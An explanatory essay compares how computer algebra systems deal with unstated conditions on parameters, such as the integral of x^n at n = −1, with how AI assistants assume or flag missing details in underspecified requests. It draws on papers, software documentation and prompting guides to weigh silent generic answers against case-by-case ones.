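# When an AI assistant should silently assume and when it should flag an unstated condition

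## Unstated conditions and how computer algebra met them

An unstated condition is something a request leaves out that affects whether the answer is correct or useful. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for the largest safe daily dose of paracetamol without saying who will take it. The figure for a healthy adult is dangerous for a small child and may be too high for someone with liver disease. If the assistant gives only the adult figure, it silently assumes that the patient is a healthy adult, but it can flag that assumption by adding that the figure is for healthy adults. Most requests leave out some condition like this, so every assistant has a policy, deliberate or not, about which assumptions to make silently and which to flag.

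Mathematical software has had the same problem for more than fifty years. If a user asks such a program for the integral of x^n, meaning a function whose derivative is x^n, it will probably return x^(n+1)/(n+1). That is correct for every n except −1, where the denominator is zero and the integral is instead the natural logarithm, ln x. The program has assumed that n is not −1, although the user never said so.

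### Answering before the values are known

A computer algebra system is a program that can factor, differentiate and integrate expressions containing variables, whereas a pocket calculator needs numbers. The field held its first conference in Washington in 1966, and *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has about a million dedicated users today. Mathematica and Maple are the best-known commercial systems, and Maxima is a free one.

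The n in x^n is a parameter, a symbol that stands for a value to be fixed later. Parameters are a large part of why these systems are useful. Corless, Jeffrey and Stoutemyer (2020) point out in *Integrals of functions containing parameters* that nobody wants a table of integrals with separate entries for x, x^2 and x^42. They grant that a user could avoid every exception by waiting until all the parameters had values, but that would lose the generality that algebra is for. Often the value does not exist yet, because a later step in the same calculation will produce it. So the system has to give an answer that may not hold for the eventual value.

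In Maple, the result of integrating x^n for n = −1 depends on the order of operations. A user who substitutes n = −1 before integrating gets ln x, but one who integrates first and then substitutes gets a division-by-zero error.

Corless and colleagues call the act of putting particular values into a formula specialization, and the specialization problem is the failure of a general formula when particular values go in. They also name the two kinds of answer a system could give. A comprehensive answer has a separate expression for every special case of the parameters. A generic answer is the one expression from that list that covers the widest range of values, so that it is right for "almost all" of them. (They admit that this is informal, and that taste may enter into which expression counts as the generic one.) For x^n the comprehensive answer has two branches:

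- ln x, if n = −1
- x^(n+1)/(n+1), otherwise

The generic answer is the second line without the word "otherwise". The list of branches grows quickly with more parameters, and one integral that Corless and colleagues take from a published collection needs seven.

Abbasi (2022) ran this integral through nine computer algebra systems in *Computer algebra independent integration tests*. Mathematica, Maple, Maxima, FriCAS, Giac and Rubi returned the power formula with no condition. SymPy, MuPAD and Mathics returned both branches.

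Sangwin (2010) argues in *Intriguing integrals* that an exceptional value matters even if it is one among infinitely many, because such values turn up in mathematics much more often than they would by random choice. He adds that a program that applies the power formula automatically can carry the error into a much longer calculation, where it is very hard to track down. Corless and colleagues give an example from physics. When a force of frequency ω drives a frictionless spring with natural frequency k, the standard solution contains the term cos(ωt)/(k² − ω²), which breaks down when ω equals k. That case is resonance, in which the swings keep growing, and an engineer should hardly overlook it. Mathematica and Maple both return the standard solution without a proviso (a condition stating when the result holds).

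For x^n, a different choice of constant avoids the exception at n = −1, a solution Corless and two colleagues credit to the numerical analyst William Kahan. An integral is only fixed up to an added constant, so (x^(n+1) − 1)/(n+1) is just as correct as the usual formula. Write ε for n + 1. When ε is small, x^ε is 1 + ε ln x plus terms in ε² and higher powers, so subtracting 1 and dividing by ε leaves ln x plus terms that vanish as ε goes to zero. A single formula therefore covers every n, provided the user takes a limit at n = −1 instead of substituting. One of the three built this formula into an early program, and the complaints were "immediate, numerous and strong", some of them from mathematics teachers who thought it was wrong. A better answer can sometimes remove the condition, but a suitable constant does not exist for every integral.

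The problem of unstated conditions is older than computers. Corless and colleagues quote the historian Thomas Hawkins on Augustin-Louis Cauchy, the French mathematician who helped make calculus rigorous. Cauchy distrusted the automatic reading of symbols and warned that most algebraic formulas are true only under certain conditions and for certain values of their quantities.

### Missing information and double meanings

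The paracetamol question is underspecified because it has one meaning but gives too little information. An ambiguous request has more than one possible meaning. For example, "how much paracetamol is too much?" could be about a single dose or a whole day.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test of whether language models can pick the right question to ask, precisely defines the difference between ambiguous and underspecified requests. In its account, a reader first turns the words into a problem, made up of variables, constraints that link them, some known values and a target, and then solves for the target. A request is ambiguous if the words fit more than one such problem. It is underspecified if the problem is clear but the constraints and known values do not determine the target. In the paper's example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The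 equation is y = x₀ − 1, which can't be solved for y without knowing x₀, the number of eggs she started with.

A computer algebra system would still return x₀ − 1 here, keeping x₀ as a parameter. That may well be the answer for a mathematician, but it doesn't tell someone whether they have enough eggs for a cake. An assistant can sometimes reply with a formula ("so many milligrams per kilogram of body weight"), but more often the user wants the value.

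The distinction matters because one fault is harder to spot than the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the wording contains the competing readings, while underspecification leaves no such trace. Users rarely know what information the model lacks, and the model can fill the gap with an assumed value and still sound confident. This argument does not by itself show how often models miss either fault.

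Papers differ on what counts as underspecified. *LHAW* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, separates ambiguity from underspecification much as Li and colleagues do. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts a question as underspecified even when the problem is a phrase with several possible referents, such as "the championship" in its title. The narrower sense is more useful for the comparison with algebra, because the integral of x^n has only one reading but is missing a value for n.

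### Why no answer can list all its conditions

No one can state everything an answer depends on. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, explained why in *Circumscription* (1980). He wanted to write down common-sense knowledge in logic, and he considered the rule that a boat can be used to cross a river. If it is a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. One can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

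McCarthy illustrated it with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. He imagines a solver who suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. If bridges are excluded, the solver proposes a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

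McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to the sensible conclusion. It lets a reasoner conclude that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. A new fact, such as a leak in the boat, can overturn this kind of conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion. He did not think probabilities would solve the problem, because people form the normal picture, with no bridge and no sea monster, before they think of such possibilities, so there is nothing yet to attach a probability to.

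Even the two-branch answer for x^n is "comprehensive" only over the parameters that somebody thought to list. It holds only if n does not depend on x, and it omits the constant of integration. It also gives ln x where many textbooks have ln |x|, because Corless and colleagues have complex numbers in mind.

Software and people therefore can't mention every condition and must assume some silently, but that doesn't justify leaving out any particular one. An assistant can sensibly say nothing about the chance that the tablets are counterfeit, but the qualification problem is no reason to leave out the patient's age.

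### Four positions

People still disagree about the conditions that a designer or an assistant could mention. One position is to answer the usual case silently. Mathematica does this for integrals without limits, and Wolfram's documentation page for *Integrate* describes the aim as results "correct for almost all values of parameters." A second is to answer only what always holds. This means giving both branches for the integral of x^n, and for paracetamol either a statement true of every patient or a separate figure for each kind of patient. A third is to ask. *Problem with integrate()* (Dodier, 2013), a mailing-list post, shows a session in which Maxima responds to the integral of x^k with "Is k equal to -1?" and returns the power formula or the logarithm depending on the reply. The fourth is to attach the condition to the answer. Mathematica does this by default for integrals over a range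 of a single variable, reporting the conditions on the parameters that make the result finite.

So these are not rival camps with one product each. The same program can take different positions on different commands.

Work on AI assistants discusses similar choices. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes models that often commit to one reading without acknowledging the others. It notes that the alternatives have drawbacks too, since a clarifying question adds a round of conversation and a long answer that covers several readings can overwhelm the user. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of research agents into Unaware, Assume (with the assumption stated) and Ask. When an assistant doesn't mention a condition, the user can't tell from the answer whether it was unaware of the condition or judged it not worth mentioning, a problem that hardly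 arises for a formula.

### Where the comparison is weak

A program can often compute the exceptions to a formula from the formula itself. *Comprehensive Gröbner Bases in Macaulay2* (Cagliero, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) presents software that takes polynomial equations with parameters and divides the possible parameter values into regions. Each region has its own Gröbner basis, a standard form of the equations that makes them easier to solve. For the expression ax + by, the software finds three regions: a is not zero; a is zero and b is not; and both are zero. These cover every possible value of a and b without guesswork. The output can be bulky. For one small system with two parameters, the program returned 230 branches, or 15 when it skipped regions it had already covered.

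This has limits even in algebra. Jeffrey, Stoutemyer and Corless (2018), in *What is the integral of x^n?*, caution that the automatic discovery of exceptional cases "is not easy". Daniel Richardson proved in the 1960s that for a broad class of expressions, no procedure can always decide whether a given one equals zero, which a program must do to know whether a denominator vanishes. Still, the exceptional cases in algebra are "often computable", whereas an assistant can't compute the circumstances that matter from the words of the paracetamol question. It has to draw on knowledge of the world to list them, and the list has no natural end.

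The missing values also differ. When a computer algebra system integrates x^n, n may not have a value yet, and there may be nobody who could supply one. The patient already has an age, and the user very likely knows it. An assistant can guess the age from the rest of the conversation or ask for it, so asking is more useful in conversation than in the middle of a long calculation.

"Almost all" also means something different when it refers to users rather than numbers. The exception at −1 is a single point on the number line, but parents of small children are a sizeable group among the people who ask about paracetamol, so an answer that suits most users can still fail a great many of them.

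McCarthy made a related distinction between puzzles and real situations. In a puzzle, he wrote, convention guarantees that nothing relevant exists beyond what the text and common sense supply, so circumscription works as a rule of inference. At a real river crossing, the same reasoning yields only a hypothesis. A question about an integral is fairly close to the puzzle, but with a question about a sick child, an assistant can only hypothesize that nothing relevant was left out.

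Last, a user can see where the generic formula fails, because n + 1 is in the denominator and substituting −1 produces an error message. But a parent who is given the adult dose for a child can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

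## The case for answering the usual case without comment

Someone who asks for the integral of x^n nearly always has an n other than −1 in mind. For that person, x^(n+1)/(n+1) is the whole answer, and a note about −1 is just more to read. In conversation, too, most people asked for the boiling point of water say 100 °C without mentioning air pressure, and hardly anyone is worse off.

Corless and colleagues would like computer algebra systems to deal with special cases far more often, but they say designers avoid full case lists because many users might find them too much information and because the lists "can quickly lead to unmanageable computations".

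Their seven-branch integral illustrates both problems. The function to integrate is (α^(σz) − α^(λz))², and the generic answer fits on one line:

(1/(2 ln α)) · (α^(2λz)/λ + α^(2σz)/σ − 4α^((λ+σ)z)/(λ+σ))

This fails if α is 0 or 1, if λ or σ is 0, or if λ = −σ. The full list has seven lines, one of which is "Indeterminate". A user with α = 2 and positive λ and σ needs only one line, but has to read through the conditions to find it.

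Keeping every case becomes a computational problem when the answer feeds into another step. A program that holds seven expressions has to carry out the next operation seven times, and each result may split again. Three such steps could produce 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 cases. Many would have contradictory conditions and drop out, but the program has to work out which ones. A person might avoid some of this work by first rewriting the problem with fewer parameters, but a program has to take the expression as given, whether from a user or from another part of the system. Corless and colleagues note that some of these "obvious" simplifications are surprisingly hard to automate.

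### Solve and Reduce

Mathematica's main command for solving equations follows this policy openly. Its reference page, Wolfram's *Solve*, contains the line "Solve gives generic solutions only." A companion command, Reduce, keeps every solution. Wolfram's *Manipulating Equations and Inequalities*, a tutorial, compares them on a tiny problem, which is to find an x that satisfies both of these equations:

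- x = 1
- x = a

If a is 1, then x = 1 is a solution. For any other a, the equations contradict each other. Solve returns an empty list, meaning no solutions, while Reduce returns "a = 1 and x = 1".

For almost every a, the empty list is right. But Solve also returns an empty list for x = 1 and x = 2, which can never both hold, so the user can't tell from the output whether a problem never has a solution or has one for a single value of a. If a later step in the calculation makes a equal to 1, the earlier answer of "no solutions" is wrong.

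Solve ignores only some exceptions. It leaves out solutions that exist only when continuous parameters satisfy an equation, such as a = 1. It also leaves out conditions that a parameter must differ from some value, so for ax = 1 it gives x = 1/a without mentioning that a can't be zero. But it keeps inequalities. For example, x² + ax + b = 0 has real solutions only for some values of a and b, and Solve includes that condition when the user asks for real solutions. The reason seems to be that an equation between parameters holds for only a tiny part of their possible values, while an inequality can rule out half of them. Solve also keeps the special solutions when the parameters have to be whole numbers, presumably because a single whole number is not a negligible part of the range.

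One of Wolfram's own examples shows how this can go wrong. The task is to find t from two equations:

- s = 2t/(1 + t²)
- c = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²)

Calculus students meet these formulas with s and c as the sine and cosine of an angle. The solution is t = s/(1 + c), but it requires s² + c² = 1. Because that is an equation between parameters, Solve returns no solution by default, but it does return one if the user states the equation as an assumption. Solve treats s and c as independent, which makes this case exceptional, whereas in trigonometry the equation always holds. The generic case for the program can therefore differ from the usual case for the user.

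Solve doesn't state this rule in its answers, but Wolfram documents it, and users can change it. The MaxExtraConditions option sets how many equations between parameters a solution may require. The default is 0, and "All" returns every solution with every condition, including a ≠ 0. Chat assistant users usually have no such documentation to consult.

### The spring at resonance

The standard objection to generic answers is the driven spring, whose usual solution breaks down at resonance. If x(t) is the position of a weight on the spring, k the natural frequency and ω the frequency of the push, the equation of motion is

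x″ + k²x = cos ωt

and the generic solution is

x(t) = C₁ cos kt + C₂ sin kt + cos(ωt)/(k² − ω²).

The first two terms describe free swinging, with C₁ and C₂ depending on how the motion starts. The last term is the response to the push. To find it, we can guess that the weight swings steadily in time with the force, so x = A cos ωt for some fixed A. Putting this into the equation gives A(k² − ω²) = 1, and dividing by k² − ω² gives A. When ω = k, the left side is zero whatever A is, so no value of A works.

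The guess fails at resonance (ω = k), where the correct term is t sin(kt)/(2k) and the swings grow in proportion to time instead of staying steady. The generic formula doesn't show this growth, which can break the machine. A user of Maple or Mathematica has to notice the problem unprompted, set ω = k and run the calculation again.

A defender of generic answers could fairly reply that the formula is alarming enough near resonance to warn a person looking at it. With ω one per cent below k, the last term is about fifty times as large as it would be for a very slow push of the same strength. This warning helps much less if the formula is an intermediate result that goes straight into the next command.

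### A constant that removes the exception

A better defence is to keep the single formula but choose it more carefully. William Kahan's alternative integral of x^n does this by adding a term that Corless and colleagues call a Kahanian constant. The term doesn't depend on x but may depend on the parameters, and it gives the formula a limit at the exceptional value.

They also describe a way to find one, which is to integrate from a fixed starting point. Starting at 1 gives

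∫₁ˣ tⁿ dt = (x^(n+1) − 1^(n+1))/(n+1) = (x^(n+1) − 1)/(n+1).

This is Kahan's formula, whose limit at n = −1 is ln x. The Kahanian constant in it is −1/(n+1).

For x = 2, the usual formula gives 100.70 at n = −0.99 and 1000.69 at n = −0.999, while Kahan's gives 0.6956 and 0.6934. Both formulas are correct integrals at each n, but only Kahan's approaches the right answer, ln 2 (about 0.6931), as n approaches −1.

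The same idea repairs the oscillator. Any multiple of cos kt can go into the solution, since C₁ is free, so one can subtract cos(kt)/(k² − ω²) from the last term:

(cos ωt − cos kt)/(k² − ω²)

At ω = k the numerator and denominator are both zero, so L'Hôpital's rule gives the limit. Differentiating each with respect to ω gives −t sin ωt over −2ω, which equals t sin(kt)/(2k) at ω = k. This is the growing oscillation that the generic formula missed. Corless and colleagues derive it from the integrals in a standard solution method to show that a program could get resonance right mechanically if its basic integrals had the right constants.

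The repaired formula also describes a spring that starts at rest in its neutral position. Setting x(0) = 0 and x′(0) = 0 in the generic solution gives C₁ = −1/(k² − ω²) and C₂ = 0, which produces the same formula. An engineer who fills in the starting conditions before choosing the frequency can therefore reach the resonant case by taking a limit, without knowing Kahan's work.

The method can save a lot of space. For the seven-branch integral, Corless and colleagues start at z = 0 and get one formula, whose limits give the special cases. But the formulas are usually longer, and they can lose accuracy in numerical work when they subtract two nearly equal numbers. If n + 1 is 10⁻¹², for example, computing x^(n+1) − 1 at x = 2 with sixteen-digit arithmetic gives only three or four correct digits. The guarantee also requires a finite starting point, so it can fail for integrals that begin at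 infinity.

Kahan's formula was an improvement, but users reacted angrily, as already described, when one of the three authors put it into an early algebra program. Corless and colleagues suggest that some teachers forgot what they themselves taught because tables of integrals had left out the constant for so long, or that the teachers feared alarming their students. Another of the three taught the idea to beginning calculus students, who "hated it."

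These two anecdotes have no numbers or comparison group, but they are more believable because they come from people who wanted the idea to succeed. They suggest that familiarity matters a great deal, since users preferred a formula they recognised that fails in a special case to an unfamiliar one that covers it. Corless and colleagues expect slow adoption because the better form is often unnecessary and more complicated than "the simpler, incorrect answer". They also concede that it might be unreasonable for one system to serve both first-year students and people who solve differential equations with parameters, unless it has something like an "expert mode".

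An assistant can sometimes word an answer so that it covers several cases without listing them. For example, "Follow the dose on the packet for the patient's age" works for both adults and children. This is less convenient than a number and may annoy a user who wanted one.

### How well language models fill the gaps

A language model usually can't work out the generic case from a formula, so it assumes whatever its training has made likely. The argument for silence therefore depends on how good those defaults are. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how good they are for developers, who write one prompt and rely on it for many different users.

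The study used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each had 20 requirements that a good answer might have to meet, such as opening with a summary or mentioning visa rules. Some requirements came from prompts already in use, and others from brainstorming and from errors in model outputs. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement was left out of some prompts and included in others. Automated checkers, some of them language models, judged the answers. The language models agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

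Yang and colleagues counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's answers met it. By that strict standard, the models guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements, though the rate varied widely between kinds of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Share guessed |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
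| Applies only to some requests | 22.9% |

The models guessed 65.2% of the requirements that came from existing prompts, so the people who wrote those prompts had often specified things the models would have done anyway. This gives some support for leaving things unsaid.

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who favours silence. A visa reminder matters only for trips abroad, much as the resonance formula matters only at one frequency, and the defaults were weakest on requirements like this. The 22.9% may even be too high, because the model-based checkers were instructed to count a requirement as met when it didn't apply. A conditional requirement could therefore pass on every request for which it was irrelevant.

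The defaults were also unstable. When the prompt changed, scores on unstated requirements had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice that of scores on stated ones. Some of the variation for stated requirements came from requirements that conflicted with each other. After Yang and colleagues removed the conflicting requirements, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and more than 7 for unstated ones.

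Updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families caused similar problems. Scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce text that a reader could skim. A careful user can learn once that the general formula for the integral of x^n fails at n = −1, but a model's default can change between versions even when the prompt stays the same.

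A developer usually discovers a bad default by reading outputs, and Yang and colleagues calculate how many the developer needs to read. Suppose a requirement applies to a share r of requests, the model violates it in a share v of those, and the developer spots a violation with probability d. Each output then reveals the problem with probability rvd, so the developer needs to read log(0.05)/log(1 − rvd) outputs to have a 95% chance of finding it. If the requirement applies to one request in five, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer spots every violation, that is about 29 outputs. The developer would have to repeat this after each change of prompt or model.

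Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a good solution either. Models met 98.7% of requirements when the prompt stated just one, but when it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, and the models seem to have overlooked others because there were so many. On Llama 3.3, an automatic search for requirements to leave out raised the average score by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. The clutter argument therefore applies to prompts too, and it favours leaving things unsaid. But the search could identify harmless omissions only because it had a list of all 20 requirements with checkers for them, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

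These models are all old now. Yang and colleagues repeated the work on health advice and lesson planning, and included a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found the same pattern, with a lower guess rate of 25.1%. Defaults have probably improved since. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it cut over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for more advanced models. That suggests developers can now leave more unsaid, though it doesn't show whether the gap between universal and conditional requirements has closed.

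### What vague questions cost

In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities and wrote a second version of each that included what the poster had left out. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting left after someone detaches a white ceiling hook. Models answered both versions, and another model graded the answers against short checklists based on the communities' own answers.

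GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the original questions and 57.6% on the explicit ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 48.5% to 56.7%, and the small GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. A question like "How do I do this?" contains no useful search terms, and web search raised GPT-5's score on the originals only to 55.6%, less than it scored on the explicit versions without search.

These gains probably overstate the harm from a silent assumption, because the explicit versions often include information the model would otherwise have to work out. One poster asked whether there were more baby dragons than the three in a screenshot. The rewrite names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who gives out the quest, so the model no longer has to recognise either. Many of the gaps are also vague references such as "this", which make a question ambiguous in the sense used here but don't leave out a value.

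Choi and colleagues removed questions that three earlier models could already answer reasonably well, which eliminated 87.6% of the questions left at that stage. Answering the usual case is likely to work best on the questions they removed. The study therefore measures the loss on hard questions and can't show how often a quick guess is good enough.

Even on this sample, unstated information explains only part of the failure. GPT-5 lost 52 points on the original questions, and the rewrites recovered fewer than ten. The evidence is mixed for Choi and colleagues' conclusion that vague questions hurt smaller models most. In Korean, GPT-5 Nano gained the most from the rewrites, but GPT-5 Mini gained slightly less than the full GPT-5. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gains ranged from 3.2 to 6.6 points, and Nano's was the smallest.

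### What developers tell their agents to do

An agent that works on a task for hours runs into far more gaps than a model that answers one question. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a user of Claude Code calls these gaps "unknowns". At each one, Claude has to make its best guess about what the user wants. An agent that stopped at every gap would be nearly useless.

Current advice to developers leans towards going ahead. For cases where the user's intent is unclear, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* offers an optional instruction that Claude should "infer the most useful likely action and proceed", using its tools to find missing details instead of guessing. Developers can instead choose the opposite instruction from the same guide, under which Claude responds to ambiguous intent with information and recommendations and edits nothing until the user explicitly asks.

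For agents that run unattended, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests a reminder that the user can't answer questions mid-task and that the agent should carry out reversible actions that follow from the request without asking. It also suggests telling the agent to pause for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. Under these rules, an agent could guess the name of a new file but not the age of the patient in the paracetamol question, because only the user knows the age and a dose can't be undone once a child has swallowed it.

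OpenAI has had to push its models in the same direction. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would make assumptions, and it supplies prompts for developers who want more initiative. One prompt tells the model not to "introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers", approval steps or safety checklists because of hypothetical risks, which comes close to telling it not to flag unstated conditions.

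The newer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, gives less support for silence. It recommends the prompt "Make reasonable, reversible assumptions to carry work forward and state them", provided this advances the task within its scope. Another of its prompts tells the model to flag any assumptions or decisions to the user. OpenAI thus agrees that an agent should usually act on the likely reading, but wants the agent to tell the user what it assumed.

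## The case for answering only what always holds

A system can avoid being wrong about an unstated condition by withholding the answer until the user supplies the condition, or by giving an answer for every value the condition might take, as Mathematica's Reduce does for equations. Either way, the user never receives a formula that fails without warning, but the answer may be useless or very long.

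### Leaving the expression alone

Stoutemyer (2011), in *Ten commandments for good default expression simplification*, sets goals for what an algebra program should do when someone types an expression and presses Enter. He puts correctness first and calls it "non-negotiable". One of his examples, for complex numbers z, is

1/√z − √(1/z)

The expression 1/√z − √(1/z) is zero for almost every z, but a program that simplifies it to 0 is wrong for every negative number, because there the two terms have opposite signs. At z = −1, for example, the first term is 1/i, or −i, and the second is √(−1), or i, so the difference is −2i.

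A strict program could return the expression unchanged until the user adds a condition that rules out negative numbers. Stoutemyer calls this "cruel", because many users will never realise that they need to add a condition and will conclude that the program can't do the simplification.

In *Certified Computer Algebra on top of an Interactive Theorem Prover*, Kaliszyk and Wiedijk describe a small prototype algebra system built inside HOL Light, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). The system simplifies an expression only if HOL Light can prove the simplification. When a user types x/x, it returns "x * inv x", meaning x times its inverse, because x could be zero. It simplifies √(x·x) to |x|, which is right for every real x. If the user then enters the assumption x > 1, the same two inputs give 1 and x.

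|x| is a good answer, arguably better than the plain x many people would write. But the user learns nothing new from "x * inv x", not even that an assumption about x would help.

Stoutemyer would let a program replace x/x with 1. The original has no value at x = 0, so the replacement adds a value there without changing any existing one. He considers this an improvement, since 1 is also the limit of x/x as x approaches zero. But he forbids losing or altering a value. Many algorithms, for instance, rewrite cx + 1 as c(x + 1/c), which is undefined at c = 0, where the original equals 1. He admits that some teachers object to adding values too, so he suggests an optional mode that keeps the condition.

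Even people who insist on strictness can disagree about x/x. Stoutemyer proposes letting users choose what counts as undefined. A teacher might exclude infinite and non-real results, while a researcher might exclude nothing.

### One integral, case by case

The integral of (α^(σz) − α^(λz))² shows what giving every case involves. Multiplying out the square gives

α^(2σz) − 2α^((λ+σ)z) + α^(2λz)

and integrating each term means dividing by ln α and by σ, λ + σ or λ. Each of those divisions can fail. When one does, the term in question has usually become a constant, whose integral is a multiple of z. The table gives the results if α is neither 0 nor 1, except in its last row.

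| Condition | Function to integrate | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| σ = −λ, λ not 0 | α^(2λz) − 2 + α^(−2λz) | (α^(2λz) − α^(−2λz))/(2λ ln α) − 2z |
| σ = 0, λ not 0 | (1 − α^(λz))² | z + α^(λz)(α^(λz) − 4)/(2λ ln α) |
| λ = 0, σ not 0 | (α^(σz) − 1)² | z + α^(σz)(α^(σz) − 4)/(2σ ln α) |
| α = 1, or λ = σ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

That leaves α = 0, where the function consists of powers of zero, which are zero for positive exponents but have no finite value for negative ones. Corless and colleagues therefore split this case according to whether the real parts of λz and σz have opposite signs, and one of the two results is the "Indeterminate" line of their list. The generic formula covers everything else, including λ = σ, where the function is zero everywhere and the formula's three terms cancel.

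Some of these exceptions are ordinary. With α = e, λ = 1 and σ = −1, the function is 4 sinh² z, which a first-year student might have to integrate. The answer is sinh 2z − 2z, but the generic formula divides by zero. But a student who typed in 4 sinh² z directly wouldn't have this problem, since that expression has no parameters.

### Guarded expressions

In 1992 Robert Corless and David Jeffrey examined how several algebra systems dealt with such exceptions. They concluded that computing all cases at once would be exemplary but not feasible, because there would be too many cases. Dolzmann and Sturm disagreed in *Guarded Expressions in Practice* (1997) and wrote GUARDIAN, a package for the algebra system REDUCE, to prove their point.

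In GUARDIAN, every result is a list of cases. Each case pairs an expression with a guard, which is a logical formula that states when the expression is valid. For x/x, the program goes through these steps:

1. It evaluates x to itself with the guard "true", since x always has a value.
2. It applies its rule for division, under which a/b has the guard b ≠ 0. That gives x/x with the guard x ≠ 0.
3. REDUCE's ordinary simplifier turns x/x into 1, and the guard stays attached.

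The user gets "1, if x ≠ 0". There is no second case, because x/x has no value at zero.

Guards can also show that an input is meaningless. *GUARDIAN*, Dolzmann and Sturm's manual chapter for the package, gives the example (√x + √(−x))/x over the real numbers. The first root requires x ≥ 0, the second requires x ≤ 0, and the division requires x ≠ 0. No number satisfies all three, so the guard simplifies to "false".

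The program needs this kind of simplification to keep the lists short. It merges cases that have the same expression and deletes any whose guard can never hold. If one guard always holds, the program drops the other cases. It can use quantifier elimination to decide whether a guard always or never holds. This procedure settles many such questions about real numbers by calculation.

Dolzmann and Sturm show the effect on min(x, |x|), the smaller of x and its absolute value. The absolute value has three cases: the unevaluated |x|, x for x ≥ 0, and −x for x < 0. The minimum also has three, which makes nine in total. The program deletes two as by-products of the unevaluated form, leaving seven. Four of the seven have x as their expression, and together their guards cover every real number, so the final answer is x, with no condition. REDUCE alone would have returned min(x, |x|) unchanged, so here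 the strict method gives a shorter and more useful answer than the ordinary one.

GUARDIAN attaches guards to the answers of an existing system, REDUCE, but it can't always correct REDUCE's rules, some of which are wrong in special cases. For example, REDUCE simplifies sign(|x|) to 1, though it should be 0 when x is 0. With guards, the user gets both answers for x = 0. GUARDIAN can't repair the integral of x^n either. Dolzmann and Sturm explain that a guarding rule for integration would have to contain as much knowledge as the integrator, so someone would have to rewrite the integrator.

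The number of cases also depends on which values are possible. Daly (2008), in *Provisos*, compares GUARDIAN with his own work on the algebra system Axiom, which expressed conditions as intervals. In ordinary arithmetic, asking whether x is zero leads to three cases: negative, zero and positive. If the system also allows infinite values, there are five.

### How quickly cases multiply

Three steps with seven cases each produce 343 cases, and simplification has to keep up with that growth. In general, a chain of N operations on matrices whose entries have K cases each requires analysing K^N cases, according to Sexton, Sorge and Watt in *Reasoning with Generic Cases in the Arithmetic of Abstract Matrices*.

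Ten operations with four cases each produce 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. At a millisecond per combination, the analysis would take about 17 minutes. With 20 operations, it would take about 35 years.

Most of those cases can be empty. In an example from Sexton and colleagues, one list contains *a* in every position before *h* and *b* from *h* onwards, and another contains *c* before *k* and *d* from *k* onwards. Their sum starts with *a* + *c* and ends with *b* + *d*. In between, it is *b* + *c* if *h* comes before *k*, and *a* + *d* if *k* comes before *h*. A full answer lists all four sums, although at most three can occur for any given *h* and *k*.

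If we add ten such lists, the full answer has 2^10 = 1,024 cases. But ten break points divide a list into at most 11 stretches, so at least 1,013 of the cases are empty whatever the values are.

Sexton and colleagues avoid this with a single formula that is correct in every case. They write the sum as if h came before k, and count a stretch as negative if its end points are in the wrong order. If k comes first, the positions between k and h receive a + c from the first stretch, −(b + c) from the middle one and b + d from the last. The total is a + d, which is right. For ten lists, the formula has 11 stretches with ten terms each, or 110 terms. Like Kahan's constant, it removes the need for a list of cases, but somebody had to invent it for this particular problem.

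The K^N count therefore describes the worst case. Dolzmann and Sturm report that an example in their manual took 119 milliseconds on a 1990s workstation, and they consider efficiency "no problem" for interactive work of that size. Stoutemyer accepts piecewise answers in principle but finds that they become cluttered when a calculation combines several of them.

### When a result has to be trusted

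The best reason to accept the drawbacks of answering only what always holds is that people build on results they didn't check. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk show a session in which Maple computes the area under e^(−(x−1)²)/√x for x from zero to infinity. Maple gets 0.4119 when it first finds a general formula with a parameter t in place of the 1 and then sets t = 1, but 1.9737 when it computes the area directly. The function stays above 0.63 from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5, so the area must exceed 0.63 and the first figure is wrong. A user who had only the general formula would have no reason to doubt it.

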